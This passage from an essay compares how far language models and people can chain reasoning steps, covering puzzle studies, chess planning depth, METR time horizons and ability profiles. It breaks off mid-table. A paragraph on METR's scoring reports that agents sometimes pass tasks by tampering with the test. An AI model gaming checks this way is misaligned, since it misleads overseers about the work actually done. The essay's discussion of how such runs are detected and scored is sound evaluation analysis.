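Sinha and colleagues interpret Apple's results as failures of execution. They argue that a model that makes dozens of correct moves on the Tower of Hanoi evidently has the right plan but then slips while carrying it out. One of Apple's own experiments fits this interpretation. Shojaee and colleagues wrote the solution method into the prompt, so that the models only had to follow it, and performance still collapsed at about the same point. The same happened with the checkers puzzle, whose solution is probably less familiar to models.

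Lawsen showed the reverse, that models can supply the plan when they don't have to carry it out themselves. Asked for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 nearly always wrote a correct one. Lawsen acknowledges running too few trials for firm statistics. Such programs are also common in textbooks and online, so the models may have been remembering more than planning.

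*BeyondBench* (2025) reports larger gains from code. GPT-5 solved 34% of Tower of Hanoi problems unaided and 78% when it could run programs. A calculator raised the score by only one point, which suggests that arithmetic wasn't the problem. Shojaee and colleagues object to tests with tools because a program can produce the right answer without showing that the model can reason through the steps. This objection is fair if the aim is to measure unaided depth, but it is less persuasive for forecasting what AI systems will be able to do, since deployed systems can usually run programs.

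But execution errors don't explain every failure. Claude 3.7 Sonnet went wrong by about the fifth move of River Crossing, far too soon for small slips to have built up. River Crossing usually allows several moves, most of which lead nowhere, while the Tower of Hanoi has a simple rule for every move. Shojaee and colleagues also suspect that large River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so models may have had fewer solutions to learn from. Their data can't show whether the early failure came from a lack of practice or a lack of planning ability.

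### Why one model can manage five steps or thousands

The size of a step can account for much of the difference. In the running sum, a step is one look-up and one addition. In the alliance task, ten agents form 45 pairs, and one new relationship may affect many of them. A model that gets each elementary operation right 99.7% of the time would have a 50% horizon of 231 steps if each step were one operation, but only five steps if each step required 45 operations.

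Tasks also differ in how much the model has to keep track of. A running sum is a single number that the model can copy from the end of its last line. A mistake in the sum carries forward but doesn't make the next addition harder. In the alliance task, one wrong relationship can lead to wrong conclusions about many other agents, which later steps build on.

Performance also depends on whether a task requires planning. GPT-5 could add more than two thousand numbers when the prompt specified which ones, but solved only about a third of *BeyondBench*'s Tower of Hanoi problems without tools. Gemini 2.5 Pro managed about 120 additions at 80% success and nearly 200 river crossings when the boat held four, but had trouble when the boat held three, even with only four or five pairs to move.

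Some differences in results come from the settings rather than the task. Chapra and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet as an ordinary model, while Apple's team tested it with thinking switched on. Temperature can matter too. Shojaee and colleagues found that R1 solved 18% of eight-disk puzzles with normal random sampling but none at a temperature of zero. Panda and colleagues used zero throughout, including for small models derived from R1, and may have underestimated some of those models. Sinha and colleagues used 0.6 for Qwen3's thinking mode, as its developer advised.

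Much newer models still failed most of the harder problems that require long chains of reasoning. *LongCoT*, a benchmark presented in 2026, contains 2,500 problems in chemistry, mathematics, computer science, chess and logic. The questions are short, but answering them takes tens to hundreds of thousands of tokens of reasoning, in steps that depend on one another. Leading models can do each step on its own. When the benchmark came out, GPT-5.2 solved 9.8% of the problems and Gemini 3 Pro solved 6.1%. GPT-5.2 is a successor to the model that added 2,176 numbers in one reply, so the ability to carry out many steps doesn't guarantee success when a model also has to manage the chain itself. Those scores predate GPT-6 Astra, and its large gains in hidden reasoning don't show how well it would do on such problems with written reasoning.

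## How many steps people can carry out

Harth's scale puts people at infinity because they could keep making progress on a problem if they had unlimited time. This rating doesn't measure how many dependent steps a person can do in their head, or how many they can do on paper before making a mistake. Most of the relevant research is on mental steps, especially in board games, where players often seem to look about five moves ahead. That is close to the four steps Harth credited to models in early 2025, but the two numbers measure different things.

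### Looking ahead in a simple board game

Planning is an internal process that nobody can observe, as *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning* points out. Researchers therefore often fit a computer model to people's moves and infer their planning depth from the model. Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, did this with an enlarged tic-tac-toe. Two players take turns placing pieces on a four-by-nine board, and the first to get four in a row wins. The game has about 12 quadrillion positions in which play can continue, so players have to think ahead.

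The computer model scores a position by counting certain patterns of pieces and weighting each one. It then searches through possible moves and replies, always extending the line of play that currently looks best for both sides and dropping lines that look poor. To reproduce human mistakes, it adds random noise to the scores and leaves out some of the patterns. The researchers tuned these settings to each player's moves. For 40 people who played one another without a time limit, the tuned models predicted 41% of the moves held back from the tuning, far better than chance.

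Planning depth is the length of the best line the tuned model finds. The line includes the opponent's moves, so a depth of six means three moves by each side. The players' choices best fitted a depth of four to six.

There are good reasons not to take this number literally. The players described planning fewer moves ahead, and earlier studies also found lower depths. The model stops searching at a random point, often long after its choice of move has stopped changing, whereas people tend to stop when more thought is unlikely to change their minds. The estimated depth fell when the researchers gave the model a similar stopping rule, but the players' moves alone aren't enough to determine exactly where people stop. The noise also accumulates along each line of play, so the model plans the first few moves concretely and the later ones only loosely.

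The effect of practice is more certain, because it appeared under a range of stopping rules. Thirty people played five sessions against the computer, and their planning depth grew by about a quarter of a move per session. Their strength rose by 90 points on the Elo scale, the rating system used in chess. Van Opheusden and colleagues attribute 36 of these points to deeper planning and 46 to overlooking fewer patterns. Among 1,000 users of a mobile app, depth also grew by roughly one move over a hundred games.

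In another experiment, 30 people had 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. Their estimated planning depth was about 0.6 moves greater with 20 seconds than with 5, but their ratings didn't improve. The tuned models suggest that people overlooked more patterns when they had more time, and that this cancelled out the benefit of planning deeper.

### Games that nobody has practised

People seem to look less far ahead in games they have never played. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested more than 1,000 people on 121 board games, nearly all of them new to the participants. In one experiment, 238 people read the rules and judged, before playing, how likely each game was to end in a draw or a win for the first player. A model that searched one move ahead explained 81% of the variation in these judgements between games, about as much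 as any model could given the noise in the judgements. A model that searched about five moves ahead explained 65%. The deeper model also used a more sophisticated method to score positions, but increasing the depth alone also worsened the fit.

These people may have reasoned in many steps even if they looked only one move ahead. The model judges a game by simulating about six plays of it against itself and using the results. Each simulated move depends on the position created by earlier moves, so each simulation is a long chain of very simple steps. A version of the model that could stop its simulations early fitted about as well, so the data don't show how long people's chains were.

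A low planning depth can also mean that the problem didn't require more. Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues tested this in *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* (2025) with puzzles on a phone. Players had 60 seconds to trace a path through a grid and collect every gem without passing through the same point twice. In some puzzles, players could succeed by always going to the nearest gem, but in others this led to a dead end, and they had to plan a route through as many as eight gems before setting off.

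The researchers wrote eight versions of a path-planning program, which looked from one to eight gems ahead. They ran each version 500 times on every puzzle and compared the results with how many gems people collected before they first turned back. For each group of puzzles, the version that looked just far enough ahead to solve them matched people's results best. People seemed to plan only as far ahead as the puzzles required, from one gem up to eight.

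The puzzles went no deeper than eight, so the experiment found no upper limit. But the analysis covers only the 65 of 160 recruits who tried at least 80 of the 90 puzzles, and they may have been unusually keen or able. Players could also see the whole grid, and some may have spotted a good route from its overall shape without planning it gem by gem. Eluchans and colleagues mention a similar explanation for why people do so well at the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities.

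### How far chess players look ahead

Chess research offers more direct evidence, because players can describe their thoughts while they choose a move. In the 1940s, the psychologist Adriaan de Groot compared players in this way and found that world-class grandmasters searched no deeper than strong amateurs. *Chess Players' Thinking Revisited* (Gobet, 1998) reports a replication with 48 Swiss players and one of de Groot's positions. The players had up to 30 minutes and weren't allowed to move the pieces, so they had to track each line in their heads. Depth is measured in plies, where one ply is a move by one side.

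| Level | Average depth (plies) | Positions mentioned | First moves considered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masters | 5.0 | 58 | 3.2 |
| Experts | 4.6 | 58 | 4.8 |
| Class A players | 3.7 | 57 | 6.5 |
| Class B players | 2.9 | 34 | 4.8 |

Masters looked significantly further ahead than class B players, and average depth rose by about 0.6 plies for every 200 Elo points. But neither the number of positions players mentioned nor the length of their longest lines differed significantly between levels. A class A player produced the longest line, at 23 plies. Gobet suggests that he didn't know when to stop, perhaps because he couldn't judge a position until it had become a very simple endgame. A stronger player recognises earlier that a position is good, and here nine plies were enough for anyone who could evaluate the resulting positions correctly.

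The strongest chess players don't always search the deepest. In an experiment by Pertti Saariluoma that Gobet describes, masters looked 5.1 moves ahead on average, while an international master and a grandmaster looked only 3.6 moves ahead. *Expertise in complex decision making* (2011), in which 22 players repeated de Groot's task, also supports his overall conclusions. These players searched substantially faster than players in earlier studies.

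Campitelli and Gobet (2004) used more complex positions and found that stronger players searched much deeper. Strong masters' depth, speed and number of positions searched were sometimes ten times higher than in earlier work, which had "vastly underestimated" how much experts can search. According to Eluchans and colleagues, classic studies put top players' average depth between 3.6 and 5.4 moves, but another study found an average of 13.8 moves for grandmasters.

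Depth also varies with what a player knows. *Specialization effect and its influence on memory and problem solving* reports that expert players search deeper in the kinds of position they specialise in. In other positions, they consider more alternatives but follow each one less far. Within their speciality, they do about as well as players who are a standard deviation stronger overall. The same person can therefore plan to different depths in the same game, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed human limit.

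One reason may be that knowledge lets players treat several moves as one step. Gobet argues that experienced players store whole sequences of moves and can run through several plies without much conscious search. For them, five plies may be one or two steps, while a beginner may need several steps to work out a single ply. *Searching for answers* (2023), a commentary on the four-in-a-row study, raises the question of whether expertise comes mostly from pattern recognition or from looking ahead. The two are probably linked. Van Opheusden and colleagues found that stronger players were better at reconstructing the important patterns on a board from memory, and suggest that this lets players evaluate more positions in the same time and so plan deeper.

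### How fast people chain mental operations

A single chess move may also involve many smaller operations. The brain recognises objects with many processors working in parallel, but when it has to combine operations in a new order, it works much more slowly and performs them one at a time. Each operation takes 100 to 500 milliseconds, according to *The Brain's Router*, which simulates this bottleneck with a network of artificial neurons. At that speed, someone could perform between 1,200 and 6,000 operations in ten minutes, so slowness can't explain why people stop after a handful of steps.

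Masters in the Swiss study mentioned a position about every 12 or 13 seconds, which is enough time for roughly 25 to 125 elementary operations. Looking five plies ahead might therefore take more than a hundred operations in a row, although players surely spend some of that time on thoughts they don't mention. A person's depth could be 5 or several hundred, depending on whether a step is a chess move or an elementary operation.

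Memory for intermediate results is a more likely limit than speed. *The focus of attention in working memory* models a task in which people remember digits paired with colours, then add or subtract the digits for two given colours. In the model, a person first retrieves both digits and then calculates the answer. This closely resembles the running-sum task that Sinha and colleagues gave to AI models, where each step was one look-up and one addition. But the colour task tests how people access two items in memory and doesn't show how many such steps they could do in a row.

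### How often people make mistakes

The four-in-a-row study contains something close to a human error rate. In its fitted models, people had roughly a one-in-five chance of overlooking any one pattern in the practice sessions. At that rate, someone whose plan depends on noticing three separate patterns would notice all three about half the time. Over the five sessions, the rate fell by about five percentage points, which would raise the chance of noticing all three to about 60%. These figures come from a model and concern attention, so they don't measure how often people reason wrongly from what they have noticed.

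People make far fewer uncorrected mistakes when they can see their work and undo it, as in the gem puzzles. The regression Eluchans and colleagues fitted to their results implies that a typical player solved about 96% of the hardest type of puzzle, which had eight gems and required planning at least five gems ahead. If each gem counts as one step, the pⁿ formula gives a success rate of 99.5% per gem and a 50% horizon of about 130 gems. This horizon is probably much too long, because the number of possible routes grows much faster than the number of gems. A puzzle with 130 gems would be far more than 16 times as hard as one with eight.

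Working on paper helps in a similar way. Someone adding a long column of numbers only has to know the latest subtotal and the next number. How many steps they can carry out then depends mostly on how often they make mistakes and how many of them they catch.

No study seems to have given people the long chains given to models, such as thousands of additions or a written procedure with 95 steps, so we don't know whether people would do better or worse than models on these tests. GPT-5 correctly added up 2,176 numbers at least 80% of the time. To match this, a person could make at most about one uncorrected error per 9,750 additions. At ten seconds per addition, a single attempt would take six hours, and the experiments on games don't show how much accuracy people lose to fatigue over that long.

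Checking could make this accuracy achievable. Suppose someone gets 1% of additions wrong, does every addition twice, and starts that addition again whenever the two answers differ. A wrong answer goes unnoticed only if the person makes the same mistake both times. If that happens in a tenth of the cases where both answers are wrong, only about one addition in 100,000 stays wrong, and a chain of 20,000 additions has a better than 80% chance of being right. This takes only slightly more than twice the work. The assumption about repeated mistakes may be too optimistic, since someone who misreads a handwritten 1 as a 7 is likely to misread it again.

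### Working on a problem for months

Harth's figure of infinity for people depends on this kind of correction. In the comments on *≤10-year Timelines Remain Unlikely Despite DeepSeek and o3*, he argued that the mistakes people make when working without aids barely affect what they achieve in a month of work on a problem. He also thinks this makes most benchmarks misleading, because such mistakes lower people's scores on a short test but would hardly matter in a long project.

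His argument assumes that people correct their errors reliably, but whether they do depends on the problem. A programmer can run the code to find errors, and a mathematician can check a proof line by line. A commenter gave forecasting as a harder case, saying they knew of no way to remove the biases from a forecast just by thinking longer. A bias affects the check as well as the original judgement, so the forecaster may approve the same mistake every time.

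Harth's own post gives a reason to doubt that time is enough. He proposes that people differ in "philosophical intelligence", the ability to make progress on a problem without clearly relevant experience. His examples include choosing a career and deciding which interpretation of quantum mechanics is true. He thinks this ability is only weakly related to IQ. If he is right, some very clever people could spend unlimited time on such questions and get almost nowhere. He calls the idea extremely speculative and asks readers to treat it separately from his main argument.

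Even someone who keeps improving forever may never reach a given level. The commenter who brought up forecasting also doubted that a person with infinite time but only a brain and a Go board could beat AlphaZero, a program that learned Go and chess by playing against itself. Go has a finite number of positions, so someone who never forgot anything or made a mistake could in principle work out perfect play, but a real person would forget earlier results long before finishing. Someone who relied on ordinary judgement instead might get slightly better every year and still never catch up with AlphaZero.

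Harth accepted the point about AlphaZero but thought it mattered little to his argument. He said that nothing people did between starting to walk on two legs and building a spaceship required as much plain sequential reasoning as beating AlphaZero would. He also said that a smart person with infinite time could win by writing a better Go program. He thought this should count, and that a language model's use of programs it has written for parts of a problem should count too.

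His spaceship example weakens his case that AGI is distant. If people got as far as spaceships without any extremely long stretch of plain sequential reasoning, a model may not need one either. It would instead need to form useful concepts, correct its mistakes and build on earlier results.

His point about programs applies equally to people and models, which is fair, but it changes what the scale measures. A person who writes a Go program leaves the long chains of steps to a computer, just as a model does when it runs code.

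The spaceship was also the work of many people over many generations, who wrote things down, found one another's mistakes and passed on what they had learned. The best evidence that human progress can continue indefinitely is therefore about groups of people with written records. Any one of those people, working alone, might well have got stuck.

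## Putting people and models on one scale

GPT-5 carried out 2,176 steps in the running-sum test, while chess masters looked about five moves ahead. To place these numbers on one scale, one has to make six assumptions:

1. A step is the same size for people and models.
2. Both have the same aids, such as paper, time and software.
3. Both have the same stored knowledge.
4. The count stops at the same success rate for both.
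5. Either both receive a plan or neither does.
6. One ability lies behind all the tasks, so that a result on one predicts results on the others.

Harth's scale puts models at 4 and people at infinity. It clearly meets only the fifth assumption, since he has in mind problems where people and models both have to find the steps themselves.

### Steps of very different sizes

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models on a simulated 32-step network attack, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours, or an average of about 37 minutes per step. One step of the running sum takes a person a few seconds. At five seconds per addition, an average step of the attack takes as long as 450 additions.

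Counting steps can therefore put people and models in the wrong order. Suppose a person gets through ten steps of the attack before going wrong, and a model gets through 2,176 additions. By step count, the model is more than 200 times ahead. But the person has done about six hours of work, while the model's additions would take a person three hours.

Error rates have the same problem. By the pⁿ formula, a system that completes the attack half the time gets 97.9% of the 32 steps right. Dividing the same attack into 14,400 five-second operations raises that figure to 99.995%, which sounds far more impressive even though the performance is the same.

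People and models may also divide the same task into different numbers of steps. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. Agents often write a program in one attempt, while a person would revise it repeatedly, and they need to look up less. If a person takes 60 actions and an agent takes 15, a count of actions would suggest that the person can reason four times as deeply, but the agent may have known more at the start.

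### Aids and plans

Large models that had to answer directly managed at most about six steps of the running sum, while GPT-5 managed 2,176 with written reasoning. Someone adding in their head would probably fall between the two. The same person might overtake GPT-5 if they used paper and did every addition twice. If both had a spreadsheet, they would almost always get the right total, so the test could no longer rank them.

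Having a plan makes a similar difference. A chess master who looks five moves ahead when choosing a move can easily play through a printed game of 80 moves, because someone else has already chosen them. The running sum is like the printed game, since the prompt lists every number to add. If we compare GPT-5's 2,176 additions with the master's five moves, only the model has been given a plan.

If both had a plan, the master's score would rise from 5 to at least 80, and probably much higher. If neither had one, GPT-5's score would surely fall, as GPT-5.2's low score on *LongCoT* suggests, but nobody knows how far.

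### Human time in place of steps

METR, whose data Ord used for his half-life model, measures a task by how long skilled people take to complete it rather than by its number of steps. It then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, called the model's 50% time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by Kwa, West and colleagues, introduced the measure and estimated the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes.

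For most tasks, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. METR takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed, which gives one slow attempt less influence than an ordinary average would. For times of one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours, compared with an ordinary average of two and a half.

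An agent then attempts each task six times. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, METR fits a logistic regression, which gives an S-shaped curve, to the relation between the agent's success and the logarithm of human time. One can write the curve as

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ),

where t is how long the task takes people, h is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls. The 80% horizon is the length at which P(t) = 0.8, which works out as h × 4^(−1/b).

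METR's early estimates put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon at 15 minutes and its 50% horizon at 59 minutes. The odds of success fall from 4 to 1 at 15 minutes to even at 59 minutes, which is about two doublings. Each doubling of task length halves the odds, so b is about 1. The curve predicts success on about 33% of two-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks.

The logarithm is useful because METR's original tasks took people anywhere from one second to 16 hours, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). On a logarithmic scale, the step from one minute to two counts as much as the step from four hours to eight.

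This method largely meets the assumptions about aids and plans, and it measures tasks in minutes instead of steps of uncertain size. It also doesn't treat a task as long just because it is repetitive. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, since many people could share the work. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

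In a note on the measure's limitations, one of the paper's main authors at METR (2026) describes the horizon as an amount of "serial human labor". Despite the similar wording, human time gives only an upper limit on sequential depth, because a ten-hour programming task may contain parts that two people could do at once.

According to the note, a time horizon is based on how long tasks take people, though people often misread it as how long an AI can work by itself. An agent with a two-hour horizon might take twenty minutes to finish a task that takes a person two hours.

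### Current values and how far to trust them

METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, is about 12 hours, after a correction in March. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

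The warning is there because METR has few tasks that long. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced a suite of 228 tasks, up from 170. Of these, 31 take people eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of the 31 and used estimates for the rest, so the figures for the best models rely mostly on estimated times. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the new suite as already nearly saturated, meaning that leading models could do most of it.

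When a model succeeds on nearly every task, there are few failures to fit the curve to. If it solves 80% of the longest tasks, the task length at which its success would fall to 50% is a guess, which may be 20 hours or 200 depending on how steep the curve is assumed to be.

The data are also sparse at shorter lengths. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the original suite had only 14 tasks of one to four hours, the range that the leading models of 2025 had reached. Solving one more of these tasks raises a model's success rate in that range by seven percentage points. Because the task topics are public, a company could also improve its score by training on similar problems, perhaps without meaning to.

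In a comment on *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, a METR author explained why there were so few tasks. The team wanted a measure that people could easily interpret, but such a measure uses data inefficiently. The team therefore made roughly the fewest tasks that would give acceptable error bars.

Those error bars remain wide. In the original suite, the upper end of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the central estimate, and in the new suite it was 2.3 times. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* points out that the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although Sonnet came out 15 months later and was obviously more capable. The measure can show a trend over several years, but it often can't rank two models released within the same year.

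Measured horizons also change when METR changes its tasks or analysis. GPT-5's horizon rose from 2 hours and 17 minutes to 3 hours and 34 minutes when METR switched to the new suite. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and affected older models less, as METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains.

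The 80% horizons are even less certain. One participant in the discussion of *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* noted that the public data contain only one human time per task, which gives little information about how much times vary between people. Estimates that allow for this variation depend heavily on the analyst's prior assumptions, and the participant thought this was already true of 80% horizons in general.

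Finally, the result depends on how METR scores cheating. Agents sometimes get a passing score without doing the task as intended, for example by tampering with the test. METR searches for such runs with language models, keywords and manual checks, and several people review the suspicious ones. Suppose an agent passes a task in four of six runs but cheats in two of those four. Its success rate is 67% if cheating counts as success, 33% if it counts as failure, and 50% if METR discards those runs. For a model that cheats often on long tasks, this choice could easily change the time horizon by hours.

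### When people fail too

A fixed success rate is a poor basis for comparing models with people, because people also fail many of METR's longer tasks. By the definition METR applies to models, the professionals who attempted its tasks had a 50% horizon of about 90 minutes, much shorter than GPT-5's.

METR plays down this comparison because the people had little incentive to persist with long tasks. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that even imperfect human data are a better baseline than a fixed 50% success rate. It proposes comparing a model's success rate with the rate people achieved on tasks of the same length. The horizon is then the task length at which the two rates are equal, with the model more reliable than people on shorter tasks and less reliable on longer ones.

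Another post, *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, is named after Claude's result by this method, which equals about 840,000 years. The author doesn't take the figure literally, and concludes that Claude has basically caught up with METR's poorly motivated participants. That doesn't show that it is better than software engineers with a good reason to finish. If well-motivated people could do about twice as well on METR's longest tasks, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 would fall to 35.9 minutes.

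The task length at which the two curves cross is so unstable because they are nearly parallel. Suppose a model succeeds on 90% of one-minute tasks and loses five percentage points with each tenfold increase in length, while people start at 80% and lose four. The lines cross at ten billion minutes. If people try harder and start at 85%, the lines cross at 100,000 minutes, or about ten weeks. A modest change in people's effort can therefore determine whether a model seems to be ahead of them at every practical length or only on short tasks.

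### What the timed people knew

METR times professionals in the relevant field who have never seen the project before. It says this probably makes its human times too long, since professionals usually know the code they work on. METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelance contractor could complete in two hours.

The horizon would be shorter if it were based on how long insiders take. If someone who knows the project needs 30 minutes for a task that takes a newcomer two hours, a model with a two-hour horizon can replace two hours of the newcomer's work but only half an hour of the insider's. A company deciding whether to replace its own programmers would care about the half-hour figure.

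Stored knowledge can also make the horizon overstate a model's capacity for sustained reasoning, even if the model's advantage in getting the work done is real. If the newcomer spends one of the two hours reading documentation that the model already knows from training, the model has to do only the other hour's worth of reasoning, but its horizon would still be two hours.

### From additions to hours

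With human time as a common unit, one can try to compare GPT-5's running sum with its time horizon. The result depends on how fast people add:

| Human time per addition | Human time for 2,176 additions |
|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 1.2 hours |
| 5 seconds | 3 hours |
| 20 seconds | 12 hours |

The total time matches METR's original estimate of 2 hours and 17 minutes if each addition takes a little under four seconds, and the later estimate of 3 hours and 34 minutes if each takes about six seconds. Both speeds are plausible for someone who has to look up each number first, so the two tests might seem to confirm each other.

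But agreement would prove little, because nobody timed people on this task, and plausible speeds would give almost any horizon between one and twelve hours. The figures also use different success rates, 80% for the 2,176 additions and 50% for METR's figure. If its error rate were constant, GPT-5 would succeed half the time at about 6,760 additions, which would take a person more than nine hours at five seconds each.

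A second model allows a fairer check of whether the running sum and METR's tasks measure the same thing. If they do, the same human time per addition should convert both models' addition counts into their time horizons. Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120 additions at 80% success, and forum user tdko reported in *tdko's Shortform* that METR had put its 50% horizon at 39 minutes. For 120 additions to take 39 minutes, a person would need nearly 20 seconds per addition, about five times as long as the GPT-5 comparison requires. The two figures differ because GPT-5 completed 18 times as many additions as Gemini, but its time horizon was only 3.5 times as long.

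Two models are too few to establish a general rule, and both sets of measurements are noisy. Still, a difference this large suggests that accuracy in simple arithmetic and success on software projects depend on partly different abilities. Even if the first model had matched perfectly, we couldn't have used its speed to predict the second model's horizon.

### Harth's objections to METR

Harth initially asked for something very like a time horizon. In the discussion below his February 2025 post, *≤10-year Timelines Remain Unlikely Despite DeepSeek and o3*, he wrote that the relevant scale runs from what a smart person can do in five minutes to what they can do in an hour, a day, and so on, and that he didn't know of a benchmark that measured this. METR published one the following month, but Harth has since called it "a flawed measure". In another comment, apparently on METR's paper, he said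 it didn't reasonably measure the ability to do long-term tasks and predicted that it was "not going to age well".

In a discussion about chess, though, Harth rejected one argument against measuring ability in human time. Someone had presented a graph in which the thinking time a person would need to match a chess engine grew exponentially with the engine's strength. Harth found this roughly plausible for stronger engines, since people can make up for a lack of skill by considering more moves, which takes exponentially more time. He didn't see how it counted against the measure. The other person replied that human time is a decent measure for chess but doesn't generalise to other tasks in the way that readers of METR's paper seem to assume, and added that people wouldn't beat chess engines even if they thought for years.

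A task that people can't complete in any amount of time has no human time, so it can't go on METR's scale. METR also counts only successful attempts when it calculates how long a task takes. A scale of this kind becomes less useful as models move beyond the tasks that at least some people can do.

Harth had also suggested, below his original post, that a task with twice as many steps takes people more than twice as long. This is probably false for adding a column of numbers, where each addition takes about as long as the last. It is more plausible for research or puzzles, where a longer solution means more wrong turns to explore and more earlier results to remember.

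If he is right, a ratio of time horizons exaggerates the ratio of step counts. If human time grows with the square of the number of steps, a model that goes from 10 steps to 20 doubles its depth but quadruples its time horizon. If each extra step doubles the time, as one might expect from the chess graph, a fourfold increase in the horizon takes only two more steps, from 10 to 12. The order of the models stays the same in every case, but the gaps between them change greatly.

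With this conversion, Harth and METR could both be right about growth. Harth expected models to gain perhaps one reliable step every fixed number of months, while METR found exponential growth in time horizons. If each extra step doubles the time people need, linear growth in steps produces exponential growth in time. Harth expected the time horizon to grow faster than linearly but not exponentially, which would follow if human time grew with, say, the square of the number of steps.

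METR claims less for its measure than Harth's criticism might suggest. It says that a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can do every intellectual task that takes a person two hours, and that an eight-hour horizon wouldn't mean AI could automate all jobs. In the note, one of the paper's main authors also complains that many people overstate the measure's precision and draw conclusions the evidence doesn't fully support.

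The case for the measure is that it compares people and models on the same tasks and its results form a regular pattern. For models released between early 2019 and March 2025, METR found that an exponential curve fitted the growth in horizons much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. Its follow-up work in other domains found similar exponential trends, although the horizons differed. There would be little reason to expect similar trends if the measure were specific to METR's software tasks.

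Harth's best argument is his earlier claim that essentially all benchmarks test his type A, the easiest kind of sequential reasoning, where one can readily check the result. METR's tasks largely fit this description because they have clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR's own findings also support him, since agents did worse on messier tasks and their performance dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

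Harth is right that a 12-hour horizon on METR's tasks doesn't show that a model can do 12 hours of open-ended research. But the measure is still the most direct comparison of people and models on long software tasks, and anyone who dismisses its trend would have to show that progress on messy work isn't following a similar one.

### One ability or several

A model's chance of success can differ widely between tasks that take people about the same time. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR. If all of METR's tasks drew on one ability, and human time measured how much of it each task required, GPT-5 would have had about the same chance of success on any two tasks of equal length. GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes is an average over tasks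 that were mostly either easy or impossible for it.

The differences between fields are larger. METR expects horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. A model might match ten hours of human work in one field and six minutes in another, a hundredfold difference. Someone who works in both fields would be far behind the model in the first and far ahead in the second, so which ranks higher depends on the tasks chosen.

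*How to game the METR plot* also questions whether the time horizon adds much information beyond a model's average accuracy. When all models attempt the same tasks, those that solve more of them will usually have longer horizons. Human completion times express this ranking in hours, but they don't show that the models differ in their ability to sustain a long chain of reasoning.

An alternative is to measure several abilities separately. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) rates tasks and models on the same set of scales. The method, summarised in Microsoft's *ADeLe*, covers 18 abilities, including attention, reasoning and knowledge of particular subjects. Each task gets a score from 0 to 5 for how much of each ability it requires. For instance, basic arithmetic would score low on quantitative reasoning,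 and a mathematics Olympiad proof much higher.

GPT-4o rated the tasks according to written criteria. The researchers then tested 15 language models and measured how often each succeeded at different levels of demand. A model's score for an ability is the level at which it has a 50% chance of success. This score resembles a time horizon, but each model has 18 scores, one for each ability.

The resulting profile shows why a model fails. If a task demands level 4 in logic and level 4 in chemistry, a model with scores of 5 and 2 will probably fail for lack of chemistry. A single horizon would show only that it failed. Microsoft reports that the profiles predicted whether models such as GPT-4o would succeed on a task with about 88% accuracy, including on unfamiliar tasks, and did better than traditional methods. How good 88% is depends on the mix of tasks, because always predicting success for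 a model that solves 80% of them would be right 80% of the time.

The profiles also help explain why some studies find that models reason well and others that they can't reason at all. Benchmarks meant to measure reasoning require very different amounts of it, and Microsoft reports that the same model can score above 90% on an easy one and below 15% on a hard one. Models managed thousands of steps on the running sum but fewer than five on the alliance puzzle. These two tasks may also differ in how much reasoning they require, as well as in the size of their steps.

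Zhou and colleagues cite two statistical analyses of language models' scores on many benchmarks, which reached different conclusions about how many abilities to distinguish. One found a single general factor, which would support ranking models on one scale. The other found three, which its researchers interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. But both analyses compared only language models, so they can't show that people differ from models in the same ways.

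The general scales rate the task itself, so they could in principle apply to people too. This would require giving the same tasks to a large group of people and finding the level at which each person succeeds half the time. Microsoft presents profiles only of language models, so they don't yet show where people would stand.

### Solving the same detective cases

Another approach is to give people and models the same problems under nearly the same conditions. *Watson & Holmes* (Leelawat and Griffin, 2026) does this with a detective board game. Each case begins with an introduction and a few questions, such as how the victim died. The player then visits about 15 locations in any order, reads the clues at each one, and answers the questions again after every visit.

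Five computer science undergraduates at University College London each solved 11 cases, with 37 questions in total, after one practice case. Twenty-two language models worked on the same cases. The case texts aren't online, so the models had probably not seen them in training. Both the students and the models chose which location to visit next without being given a plan, and the models visited locations in much the same order as the students did.

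Each answer earned between 0 and 3 points. The overall score averaged the final result with the average result over the whole case, so it rewarded early solutions:

| Player | Average over the case | Final answers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.79 | 2.41 | 2.10 |
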